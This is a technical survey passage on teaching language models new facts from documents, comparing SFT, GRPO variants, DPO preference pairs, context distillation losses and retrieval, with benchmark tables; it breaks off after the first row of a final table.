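Hou and colleagues built two benchmarks. BLANK has 776 documents about things unfamiliar to the base model, Qwen3-4B. COUNTER has 252 documents that contradict what it had learned. To make the COUNTER documents, they had the model write encyclopedia articles from memory and had Gemini 3.1 Pro replace the names, dates and numbers. In one article, a studio called Aetheris released the game *Resident Evil Village* in 2034, when in fact Capcom released it in 2021.

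Both benchmarks include questions about single facts, questions that ask for two to four separate facts, and questions that need an inference, such as working out an age from two dates. For COUNTER, the researchers also sampled five answers to each single-fact question and measured the share of questions for which at least one answer gave the old belief. The table's last column gives this relapse rate, where lower is better. The first row is the untrained model, and the second is the same model with the source document in its prompt. The last four rows share GRIN's first two stages and differ only in the third.

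| Method | BLANK: single / several / inference (%) | COUNTER: single / several / inference (%) | Relapse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4 / 1.0 / 0.6 | 2.8 / 0 / 4.2 | 89.9 |
| Untrained, with document | 76.5 / 34.8 / 36.6 | 84.1 / 43.1 / 45.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-Tuning (varied SFT) | 54.5 / 11.3 / 7.1 | 35.1 / 8.3 / 30.5 | 38.1 |
| Third stage: SFT | 27.6 / 5.5 / 9.3 | 36.4 / 0.9 / 20.8 | 39.6 |
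| Third stage: GRPO | 5.3 / 0 / 0.2 | 23.0 / 3.7 / 15.8 | 24.9 |
| Third stage: LUFFY | 35.2 / 9.6 / 16.4 | 34.7 / 25.7 / 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Third stage: Golden-GRPO | 52.5 / 21.2 / 31.7 | 54.6 / 34.4 / 42.4 | 24.1 |

On BLANK, GRIN matched the best SFT method on single facts and did much better on questions that needed several facts or an inference. Judging by the percentages, there were about 183 inference questions, of which GRIN answered 58 correctly, LUFFY 30 and Self-Tuning 13. These gaps are too large to be luck. On COUNTER's multi-fact questions, GRIN led LUFFY by only about 9 of 109 questions, which could be chance.

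The run with SFT in the third stage is the most useful control, because it used the same questions and golden answers as GRIN. It did far worse, so the extra data doesn't explain GRIN's lead. The amount of training doesn't explain it either. Hou and colleagues continued the SFT baselines for up to 50 passes on COUNTER, and the baselines levelled off after about 15, well below GRIN.

Plain GRPO shows what negative signals do when the group contains no correct answer. On BLANK, it scored lower than the untrained model on all three question types, even though it started from a model just trained on the facts with SFT. On COUNTER, it returned to old beliefs about as rarely as Golden-GRPO but learned less than half as many of the new single facts, so penalizing an answer can remove a wrong belief without teaching the right one.

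Golden-GRPO also pushes wrong answers down, but it does not collapse as the SE-Bench runs did. Possible reasons are that it starts after SFT, clips the negative pushes, and penalizes drift from a reference model with a coefficient of 5, which Hou and colleagues describe as far above the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1.

On COUNTER, GRIN's advantage over Self-Tuning was much smaller with Llama 3.2 3B than with Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the three question types, GRIN scored 30.5 per cent and Self-Tuning 27.2 with Llama, compared with 43.7 and 24.6 with Qwen. The model that wrote the golden answers got about a quarter of single-fact questions on BLANK wrong even when it could read the document, so GRIN, like RLAG, can teach a model its own reading mistakes. Hou and colleagues tested a single round of training and leave open whether repeated rounds would cause forgetting.

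### Preference pairs scored without the document

DPO can apply the same idea more simply. The model writes the preferred answer with the document and the rejected answer without it, and the loss scores both as answers to the question without the document. The pair is almost the same as RLAG's, but half of DPO's gradient is closed-book SFT on the document-based answer.

In an early version, *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (2024), Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues began with 1,000 Wikipedia articles and 5,780 questions that GPT-3.5 wrote about them. After an SFT stage, the model answered each question ten times with the relevant passage and ten times without it, and a separate classifier measured how much the answers contradicted each other. The researchers dropped a question if the answers written with the passage disagreed, which suggests an unreliable target.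 They also dropped it if the answers written without the passage mostly agreed with the preferred answer, which was written with it, because this suggests that the model already knew the fact. For each remaining question, the rejected answer was the closed-book answer that contradicted the preferred one most strongly.

The second filter matters because DPO makes the rejected answer less likely even when it is correct and differs from the preferred answer only in wording. For the same reason, RLAG switches off the answer terms when both picks match, but this rule is easier to apply to a fixed list of options than to free text.

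GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on 200 new questions. The preference pairs were much more useful when the preferred answers were written with the passage. With Llama 2 7B, the model trained on those pairs won 40.4 per cent of the comparisons and lost 9.9 per cent. When the preferred answers were written without the passage, it won 25.4 per cent and lost 22.8 per cent. Filtering the pairs also protected general ability. On five standard benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 53.1 per cent after SFT, 53.3 per cent after DPO on the filtered pairs and 50.9 per cent after DPO on all of them.

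This is weak evidence about learning new facts, however. The test questions came from a separate set of articles, and Wikipedia was probably in the models' original training text. The gains more likely came from the models getting better at choosing among facts they had already partly learned.

#### Autonomous Learning

Another group proposed a similar method, Autonomous Learning, in the same year in *LLMs Could Autonomously Learn Without External Supervision* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and published fuller results in *Unlocking LLMs’ Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2025). In the first stage, the model reads each document, writes a question and an answer, and trains on them with SFT. This stage is called "open-book learning", which is misleading because the document is missing during the weight update, as in SE-Bench's closed SFT. In the second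 stage, the model writes new questions and answers from the documents, answers the questions again from memory, and trains on the resulting pairs of answers with DPO.

With Llama 2 7B, Autonomous Learning averaged 47.9 per cent across common-sense, medical and Wikipedia questions, compared with 42.4 for SFT, 36.3 for continued pretraining and 29.9 for the untrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B on the English medical exam that RLAG also used, it raised accuracy from 38.6 to 43.1 per cent, compared with 40.5 for SFT. This 2.6-point lead over SFT is the same as RLAG's, although the two groups scored answers differently.

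The next table shows what each stage contributed for Llama 2 7B on four tests. In the last two rows, the first stage uses all the documents, but the DPO pairs come from only some of them.

| Training | OpenBookQA (%) | MedQA, Chinese (%) | MedQA, English (%) | CNPLE, medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 19.3 |
| SFT stage only | 40.0 | 51.4 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| DPO stage only | 44.4 | 52.6 | 33.7 | 42.3 |
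| Both stages | 53.0 | 58.2 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| Both, without the rejected answer | 33.6 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| Both, DPO on 30% of documents | 50.2 | 56.9 | 36.6 | 45.6 |
| Both, DPO on 5% of documents | 38.6 | 51.6 | 34.2 | 39.5 |

Ji and colleagues read the fifth row as proof that the rejected answer matters. They argue that without it, the second stage resembles more of the first, and the model overfits. But on the Chinese medical exam, the model lost all its gains from the SFT stage and scored slightly below the untrained model. Extra SFT on new questions should not cause such a large drop, so the run may have become unstable. A better control would continue SFT on the new questions and stop when validation accuracy peaks.

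### When preference pairs add something to SFT

DPO on 30 per cent of the documents (see the row above) improved on the SFT stage by roughly four fifths as much as DPO on all of them. The pairs could not have taught the model the facts in the other 70 per cent, so most of the gain must come from something that carries over between documents, such as getting better at recalling and using what SFT has already stored.

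*Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested that idea more directly with a method called PaST. The researchers trained a model on one set of documents with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. They subtracted the weights after SFT from the final weights and added the difference to another model that had learned different documents through SFT alone. On SQuAD questions asked without the passages, the combined model scored 56.9 per cent, against 47.0 for SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data. The reinforcement learning never used the new passages, so the added weights could not have contained their facts.

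They also found that the weight changes from SFT and from reinforcement learning were almost perpendicular. Unrelated changes to millions of weights tend to be almost perpendicular too, but two separate SFT runs produced clearly correlated changes, so the result probably reflects a real difference in what the two kinds of training do.

Preference pairs look much weaker for teaching facts that a model does not know at all. When Hou and colleagues tested Autonomous Learning on BLANK, the trained model answered 43.4 per cent of single-fact questions, 2.1 per cent of multi-fact questions and 6.6 per cent of inference questions. Self-Tuning, which uses no rejected answers, did better on all three. Ji and colleagues found the opposite order on their own tests, where the models already knew some of the material.

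Preference pairs are more promising when a model confidently believes something false, because the rejected answer is then the belief to be removed. Hou and colleagues' relapse rates give only mixed support for this. Models trained with Autonomous Learning reverted to the old belief on 37.6 per cent of COUNTER questions, hardly better than the 38.1 per cent for Self-Tuning. Golden-GRPO reached 24.1 per cent by sampling the model's answers afresh throughout training, so it could keep reducing the probability of whatever wrong answer the model currently gave. RLAG also refreshes its rejected answers, but only five times per question.

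RLAG's largest gains came on current events, where the facts were new and, by this pattern, preference pairs should help least. This is a further reason to credit those gains to the repeated document term rather than the preference terms.

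## Distilling the effect of a document into the weights

Preference pairs and rewards use a model's predictions with a document in its prompt only to choose between answers. *Context distillation* uses the full predictions. A teacher model has the document in its prompt, and a student model, usually a copy of the teacher, does not. The loss is the gap between their predictions, and training reduces it until the student gives every possible next token about the same probability as the teacher does. Nie and colleagues set the same goal for RLAG, but their loss approaches it only indirectly.

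### Measuring the gap

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens the model knows. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. For a question $x$, retrieved documents $Z_x$ and an answer $y$, let $p_t=\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,Z_x,y_{<t})$ be the teacher's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ the student's. The two usual losses are

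$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

The answer $y$ fixes the positions at which training compares the two models, but it is not the target.

A teacher with the AlphaFold snippet in its prompt can correctly start its answer with "Google", for "Google DeepMind", or with "Deep", for "DeepMind" alone. In this example, the teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and we ignore all other tokens. For three possible students, the table gives the SFT loss on the teacher's top choice, "Google", and the two divergences.

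| Student | "Google" | "Deep" | SFT loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Same as the teacher | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost always "Google" | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.46 | 0.35 |

SFT favours the student that gives almost no probability to one of the two correct answers. Forward KL is highest for that student because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, which is 0.3 for "Deep". Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so an answer the student rarely gives has little effect on the loss. A preference loss that ranked "Google DeepMind" above "DeepMind" would lower the probability of a correct answer.

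On average, SFT on many answers sampled from the teacher has the same gradient as forward KL on those answers. Distillation gets that signal from a single answer, without sampling noise.

### Prompt distillation

Early work on context distillation mostly dealt with styles and instructions. One of the first distilled prompts, for example, contained fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues applied the method to facts in ordinary documents, using a three-step procedure they called prompt distillation.

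1. The model reads a document and writes questions about it, then answers them. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 1.5 for variety. The temperature divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely.
2. The original model, as teacher, reads the document, a question and its answer, and gives a distribution at each position of the answer.
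3. The same network with a LoRA adapter switched on, as student, reads only the question and the answer. Training updates the adapter to reduce the forward KL, with both distributions flattened by a temperature of 2.

A wrong word in a sampled answer does little harm, because the teacher's distribution at that position still favours the right one.

Kujanpää and colleagues used four collections of about 200 documents each: Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They tested the models on 1,000 questions per collection without giving them the documents. SFT used the same training questions as prompt distillation, with answers that the model wrote at a temperature of 0.25. Llama 3 8B graded the answers, and about 2 per cent of its grades were clearly wrong in a manual check. The table gives average accuracy over the four collections.

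| Model | Untrained (%) | CPT (%) | SFT (%) | Prompt distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 46.5 | 80.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.6 | not tested | 81.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.5 | not tested | 72.5 | 79.2 |

Both SFT and distillation scored far higher here than most methods in the earlier sections, and the main reason is probably the number of training questions. The model wrote 30 for every test question, or one for every 8 to 12 tokens of text, while the current-events training set for RLAG had one for about every 40 tokens. Most test questions therefore ask about a fact that some training question also covers. The adapters were also very large. The researchers used a rank of 1,024 for the 8B model, which gives an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix half as many trainable values as the matrix itself.

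Distillation needed fewer training questions than SFT. On the New York Times articles, it reached 93.0 per cent with 20 training questions per test question, while SFT needed 200 to reach 93.3. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the teacher did not help the 8B student overall. The researchers suspect that some of the student's training then goes into copying the larger model's style.

Kujanpää and colleagues tested whether the model could reason with the facts it was trained on, using 1,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. The training questions covered one paragraph at a time. Llama 3 8B scored 53.0 per cent before training, 68.9 after SFT and 73.7 after distillation, with 100 training questions per paragraph. The model clearly knew many of these facts already, so this is weaker evidence of learning than the results on the four collections.

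Distillation also caused less forgetting than SFT. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B averaged 38.3 per cent before training, 34.0 after distillation and 31.9 after SFT. The researchers then added general instructions to the training data and penalised the student for diverging from the original model's distribution on them, similar to the penalty Kaplan and colleagues found effective. This raised the MMLU-Pro average to 37.2 and lowered accuracy on the documents by only about half a point.

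#### Forward or reverse

Kujanpää and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with reverse KL on the same kind of teacher-written answers. At a distillation temperature of 1, reverse KL averaged 81.3 per cent, hardly better than SFT, while forward KL averaged 86.8. At a temperature of 2, reverse KL averaged 86.4 per cent and forward KL 88.4.

The gradients suggest why reverse KL is worse at teaching new facts. If $s_v$ is the student's raw score for token $v$, then at one position

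$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial s_v}=q(v)-p(v),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial s_v}=q(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right].$$

Suppose the teacher reads a new name in the document and assigns it a probability of 0.99, while the student assigns it 0.001 and puts the rest on a familiar name. Forward KL pushes the new name's score up with a gradient of 0.99. Reverse KL pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.01, because the reverse KL gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for that name. In this example, a temperature of 2 makes the reverse KL gradient about seven times larger, which fits the smaller gap between the two losses at that temperature.

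### Deep Context Distillation

Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, trained a separate small LoRA adapter for each document. A developer can load an adapter when it is needed and delete it to remove the document. Their loss adds a second term to forward KL:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h^{l}_{p}-h^{l}_{q}\rVert_1}{\lVert h^{l}_{p}\rVert_1},$$

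where $h^l_p$ and $h^l_q$ are the teacher's and student's activations at layer $l$. The extra term gives each layer of the adapter a target of its own.

The method compares the teacher's and student's predictions on the same text. In the *document* variant, this text comes from the document itself, which is cut into chunks. The teacher reads one chunk and predicts the next, and the student predicts the same text without having read the first. The student can match the teacher only by storing whatever in the first chunk helps to predict the second. In the *synthetic* variant, a language model writes summaries of each chunk, or questions and answers about it, and the comparison uses those instead.

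Caccia and colleagues tested the adapters on QuALITY, which has four-option questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens, and NarrativeQA, which has free-text questions about texts of roughly 60,000 tokens. They scored NarrativeQA by word overlap with a reference answer (Rouge-L). They also trained a second adapter, the "extractor", on labelled questions about other documents so that it learned to answer questions of this type. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with no document in the prompt. Each cell gives the score without the extractor, then with it.

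| How the document adapter was trained | QuALITY (%) | NarrativeQA (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|
| No document adapter | 27.8 / 39.3 | 12.5 / 20.9 |
| Next-token prediction on the document | 27.0 / 40.9 | 17.9 / 22.3 |
| Distillation on the document | 31.1 / 45.8 | 24.5 / 31.2 |
| Distillation on summaries and question-answer pairs | 39.0 / 59.1 | 27.3 / 33.8 |

The second and third rows train on the same documents, so most of the difference between them comes from the loss. Without the extractor, next-token prediction, which RLAG also uses as its document term, produced no measurable gain on QuALITY, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

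Much of the remaining gain comes from the rewritten text. Training on three kinds of synthetic data with ordinary next-token prediction gave 36.6 per cent accuracy on QuALITY, against 40.0 for distillation on the same data. With the extractor, the scores were 58.4 and 60.5. Lee and colleagues also found that varied rewrites help without a teacher. Matching activations added little. In an ablation on 140 NarrativeQA documents, removing it lowered the score from 23.1 to 21.7 without the extractor and made no difference with it.

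These tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers told the system which document each question was about and loaded that document's adapter.

### Scoring the student's own answers

Both methods train the student on text it didn't write, usually the teacher's. At test time the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and training may not have covered such cases. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this "exposure bias" by training the student on its own answers. The student first answers the question without the context. The teacher then reads the context, the question and the student's answer, and training reduces the reverse KL between their predictions at every position, counting only the student's 256 most likely tokens. This lowers the probability of tokens that the student rates as likely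 and the teacher rates as unlikely. The method is *on-policy* because the training text comes from the model being trained, while methods that use the teacher's text are *off-policy*.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on tips that a model had extracted from earlier maths problems and games, and on system prompts optimised for a task, but not on documents containing new facts. For example, they distilled a medical system prompt into Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. Before distillation, the model scored 59.4 per cent without the prompt and 66.4 per cent with it. It scored 71.0 per cent after off-policy distillation and 76.3 per cent after on-policy distillation. A system prompt cannot contain the answers to 500 medical questions, so the model must have improved at using what it already knew.

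The gains over off-policy distillation were smaller elsewhere. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the method scored 53.9 per cent against 51.6, a difference of three maps out of 128. In the maths and game experiments, the researchers saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the results. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure in rounds, again only on text games.

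In the most direct test on facts, off-policy training worked better than on-policy training. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour" and trained Qwen3-4B to answer "What is Sne's coach?" The answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long, with eight facts of each length, and only exact matches counted. With off-policy distillation, the model learned answers of all lengths quickly. With on-policy distillation, it learned shorter answers first, and after 200 passes it still did worse on the 32-token answers than on the rest.

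On-policy training delays the learning of new names because the student trains on its own answers. If the student starts an answer with the wrong name, the teacher's predictions for later positions continue that name and provide little information about the right one. The student can learn the second token of a new name only once it has begun to write the first. Reverse KL's weak push towards unfamiliar tokens probably adds to the delay.

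Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern in maths. They sorted problems by how often the untrained model solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy distillation did better than off-policy on problems the model already solved more than 60 per cent of the time, but barely helped on problems it had never solved. In their own method, the student writes an answer and the teacher rewrites only the part identified as wrong. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight maths benchmarks to 48.0 per cent, against 42.4 for on-policy distillation, but they did not report testing it on the invented facts.

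### Gains without the right content

In on-policy distillation for maths, the teacher usually sees a correct solution to the problem. Hao and colleagues (October 2026) replaced it with solutions to other problems, unrelated worked examples, or wrong solutions, and retrained Qwen3-8B each time. Accuracy on three competition benchmarks still rose substantially, and in some cases the unrelated solutions worked better than the correct ones. This makes many of the maths results hard to interpret.

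They then gave the teacher only a general instruction, with no solution at all. The table shows the average gain on the three benchmarks.

| Teacher's context | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "Brief": answer as quickly as possible | 17.5 |
| "Decisive": choose one approach and do not backtrack | 16.9 |
| Correct solution | 10.6 |
| "Critical": question every step | 1.7 |

The two instructions that helped most also made the teacher's distributions much more concentrated. The student seems to have learned to commit to an answer, an ability that does not depend on the particular problem. Higher scores after context distillation therefore do not prove that the student absorbed the context.

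How far this finding applies to facts depends on the test. An instruction to be decisive could not teach a model that Sne's coach is Cour. It also could not easily explain a rise from 36 to 88 per cent on questions about particular Reddit posts and product reviews, and Kujanpää and colleagues' SFT baseline would have shared any benefit from a better answering style. The finding matters more when the model already knows much of the material and the gain is small, as with RLAG's 7.2-point gain on the medical exam but not its 25-point gain on current events. A developer can check whether the documents caused a gain by repeating the training with each question paired with the wrong documents. If most of the gain remains, the documents' content did not cause it.

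### Putting the context back

If a model has absorbed a document, putting the document back in its prompt should not make it do worse. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with on-policy distillation on 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, returning the context lowered accuracy, and the trained model got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

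Before training, the medical system prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 60.0 to 73.2 per cent. After training, the model scored 74.8 per cent without the prompt and 65.3 per cent with it, and adding the prompt turned 15.7 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. In the games, this "harm rate" reached 41.2 per cent. Some of that harm is probably chance, because the researchers sampled the moves, and a second attempt can fail even with the same prompt. The medical test had no such randomness.

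The loss explains why this can happen. It trains only the student's predictions without the context, so the same weights can drift in any direction when the context is present. Wang and colleagues added the term

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the context, and blocked the gradient through the first distribution. This pulls the model's predictions with the context towards its predictions without it and costs one extra forward pass per step. The harm rate fell in 12 of the 14 settings, by 7.2 points on average, and for Llama 3.2 3B on the medical questions it fell to 1.6 per cent. The term is a poor choice when the student has learned only part of what the context offers. In one game, the model had won 86.5 per cent of the time with the context, and the added term cut this to 70.1. All of these results come from one training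 run per setting.

The contexts were system prompts and hints, so the harm rates do not carry over directly to documents. Caccia and colleagues provide some evidence on documents. They tested their adapters on 400 questions about the clinical records of 20 fictional patients. With the whole record in the prompt, the model scored 79.0 per cent without an adapter and 75.3 with the adapter for that record. An adapter trained by next-token prediction lowered the score to 65.6. Adding the extractor removed the harm. Kujanpää and colleagues' distilled models did about as well with retrieved documents as the untrained models. Returning a document to the prompt can therefore do harm but does not always, and a developer who plans to use retrieval as well should measure the effect.

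### RLAG and distillation, term by term

The table compares RLAG with the three distillation methods in their standard forms.

| | RLAG | Prompt distillation | Deep Context Distillation | On-Policy Context Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the scored answer | With passages for the preferred answer, without for the other | Question only | No document | Question only |
| Text scored | Two of the listed options | Answers written with the document | Summaries and question-answer pairs, or the document's next chunk | The student's own answers |
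| Signal at each token | Raise or lower that token | Teacher's probability for every token | The same, plus activations | Teacher's probability for 256 tokens |
| Source of the target | The model as it trains | Original model | Original model | Original model |
| Trains on document text | Yes | No | In one variant | No |
| Extra work | Ten option scores per five-option question | One teacher pass per answer | Writing summaries, and one teacher pass | Writing an answer and one teacher pass at every step |

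In distillation, the prediction with the document is a fixed target, and training moves the closed-book prediction towards it. RLAG's augmented term instead changes the prediction with the document. That term trains the model to use the passages in its prompt, so RLAG's performance might drop less when documents are put back in the prompt, although the results on SE-Bench are evidence against this.

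RLAG's teacher also changes during training, which Nie and colleagues expect to help. Ye and colleagues found that a changing teacher hurt on-policy distillation. When the teacher changed along with the student, some runs diverged, and the trained model won 18.8 per cent of Sokoban games, compared with 53.9 per cent with a frozen teacher. RLAG may be more stable because it updates its target less directly, through the choice of an option.

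The document term gives RLAG wider coverage than prompt distillation because it trains on every sentence of the retrieved passages. Prompt distillation teaches only what its generated questions cover, and it needs thousands of them. But next-token prediction was the weakest way to store a document in Caccia and colleagues' tests, and their document variant shows that a distillation loss can make better use of the same raw text.

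The compute these methods need is hard to compare because the hardware and data differ. Prompt distillation of 339,000 tokens of New York Times articles into Llama 3 8B scored 93.0 per cent after 2.75 hours of training, not counting the time to generate the questions, and 93.6 per cent after the full 24-hour run on one GPU. RLAG took 8 GPU hours for 51,500 tokens of current events. On-policy methods need more compute per step because the student has to generate a new answer each time.

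RLAG's training program already scores every option with and without the passages, which is enough for a simple distillation loss. The scores with the passages can be converted to probabilities $p(o)$ for each option $o$, and the scores without them to $q(o)$. Minimising $\sum_o p(o)\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$ with $p$ held fixed would train the closed-book ranking directly. If the model gave two options similar probabilities after reading the passages, the student would learn to do the same, instead of treating a narrow winner as certain.

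## Retrieval at inference compared with knowledge in the weights

Every training method described so far tries to make a model answer without a document as well as it would with the document in its prompt. The natural benchmark is therefore the same model with the documents in its prompt, but Nie and colleagues did not report that score for RLAG. Other researchers have run this comparison for plain fine-tuning and for distillation, and the model with the documents has nearly always done better. The size of the gap depends mostly on how good the competing training is and how many documents the weights have to store.

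### Early comparisons

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues compared RAG with continued pretraining (CPT) on three 7-billion-parameter models. They tested new knowledge with 910 multiple-choice questions about US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training text ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from short chunks of Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained each model on such chunks for up to five passes, once with the original text and once with ten paraphrases of every chunk. They then tested each model with and without retrieved chunks in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 25.

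| Model | Untrained | RAG | CPT | CPT with paraphrases | CPT and RAG | CPT with paraphrases and RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 32.6 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.0 | 82.6 |

Even with paraphrases, the trained models without documents scored 19 to 31 points lower than the untrained models with them. Training also made every model worse at using documents, by 4.5 to 26 points. The test suits retrieval because each question comes from a single chunk, which a search will usually find. RLAG's current-events task has a similar structure and the same scoring method, and RLAG's best result on it was 54.9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that a simple search would have easily beaten RLAG on the task where RLAG gained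 most.

RAG's lead was smaller on five MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, which the models already partly knew. Ovadia and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on these subjects, testing each model on each subject with and without worked examples in the prompt. RAG beat CPT in 28 of them. Adding CPT to RAG raised accuracy in 8, lowered it in 17 and left it unchanged in 5. The RAG scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried one to five retrieved chunks and reported the best result each time. Mistral 7B's accuracy on anatomy ranged from 61.5 to 68.1 per cent depending on the number of chunks, and no number was reliably best.

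Retrieval should help most with obscure facts, which appear rarely in training text. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) tests this by asking twelve models questions such as "In what city was Lisa Miller born?" The researchers used a form of LoRA to fine-tune the models on question-answer pairs, which a language model wrote from the summary at the top of each relevant Wikipedia page. They tested each model with and without fine-tuning, in both cases with and without the summary in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for four of the models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about mostly little-known subjects.

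| Model | Neither (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Summary in prompt (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-small, 80 million parameters | 2.7 | 7.3 | 47.5 | 61.4 |
| StableLM2, 1.6 billion | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning helped small models use the summary but did little for large ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. When Soudani and colleagues updated all of StableLM2's weights, it answered 25.7 per cent of the questions without the summary, more than it did after LoRA. With the summary in its prompt, it answered only 32.5 per cent, compared with 82.1 per cent after LoRA. A developer who tested it only without documents would have chosen the version that was much worse at using them.

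These figures assume that the search always finds the right page. DPR, a neural search method, ranked the right page first for 59.4 per cent of the PopQA questions, and BM25, a keyword search, did so for 40.1 per cent. Without further training, Llama 3 scored 61.5 per cent with DPR's results in its prompt and 51.3 per cent with BM25's, both far above the 32.8 per cent it reached with fine-tuning alone. That fine-tuning was not very thorough, however, and SFT did much better on other collections when Kujanpää and colleagues trained on dense sets of questions.

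In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on questions that require combining several facts about events of 2024, which the models had not seen. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the highest accuracy, averaging 84.3 per cent across the three models, compared with 69.3 per cent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), 34.7 per cent after continued pretraining (CPT) and 29.3 per cent before training.

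It is hard to tell how much of the SFT result comes from stored knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote two questions about every 200-token chunk of text. The researchers trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so nearly every test question had training questions about the same few sentences. They also gave the fine-tuned models a classification head, an extra output layer that scores each option, while the other models chose a letter by next-token probability. SFT gained more than 40 points in every subject of QASC, a set of science questions about mostly familiar facts, so the models may have learned to recognise how right answers are worded. Yang and colleagues note that SFT can mix this effect with gains in knowledge.

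### The Amazon comparison

Weak training could explain much of retrieval's lead in these early tests. In *Where Should a Document Live* (September 2026), Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon gave the competing methods the same strong training data. They compared putting a document in the prompt, the weights, or the model's stored attention values.

Attention is how a model uses earlier text. Each layer computes a *key* vector and a *value* vector for every token. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's *query* vector with all the earlier keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. A server can save a document's keys and values, called the *KV cache*, and load them instead of processing the text again. Because the model has access to the document only through these vectors, a shorter cache can also replace the full one.

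The researchers tested two kinds of short cache. *Compaction* computes a cache that reproduces the model's attention over the full document, and needs no training. A *Cartridge* is a cache whose values the researchers train. They also trained three versions of the weights: a LoRA adapter on the feed-forward matrices of every layer, a small extra network in every layer (an MLP adapter), and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Each document had its own cache or set of weights.

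To create their training data, GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model, wrote questions and other requests about parts of each document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the text in its prompt. The student was also Qwen3-8B but did not see the text, and the loss was the forward KL divergence from the previous section. Every trained method used the same 40,000 examples per collection, for five collections: fictional patient records (LongHealth), stories and articles (QuALITY), research papers (QASPER), company earnings reports (FinQA) and IBM support notes (TechQA).

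#### One document, the right one

The researchers first gave each method the one document that contains the answer. The scores are accuracy, except on QASPER, where they measure word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | LongHealth | QuALITY | QASPER | FinQA | TechQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
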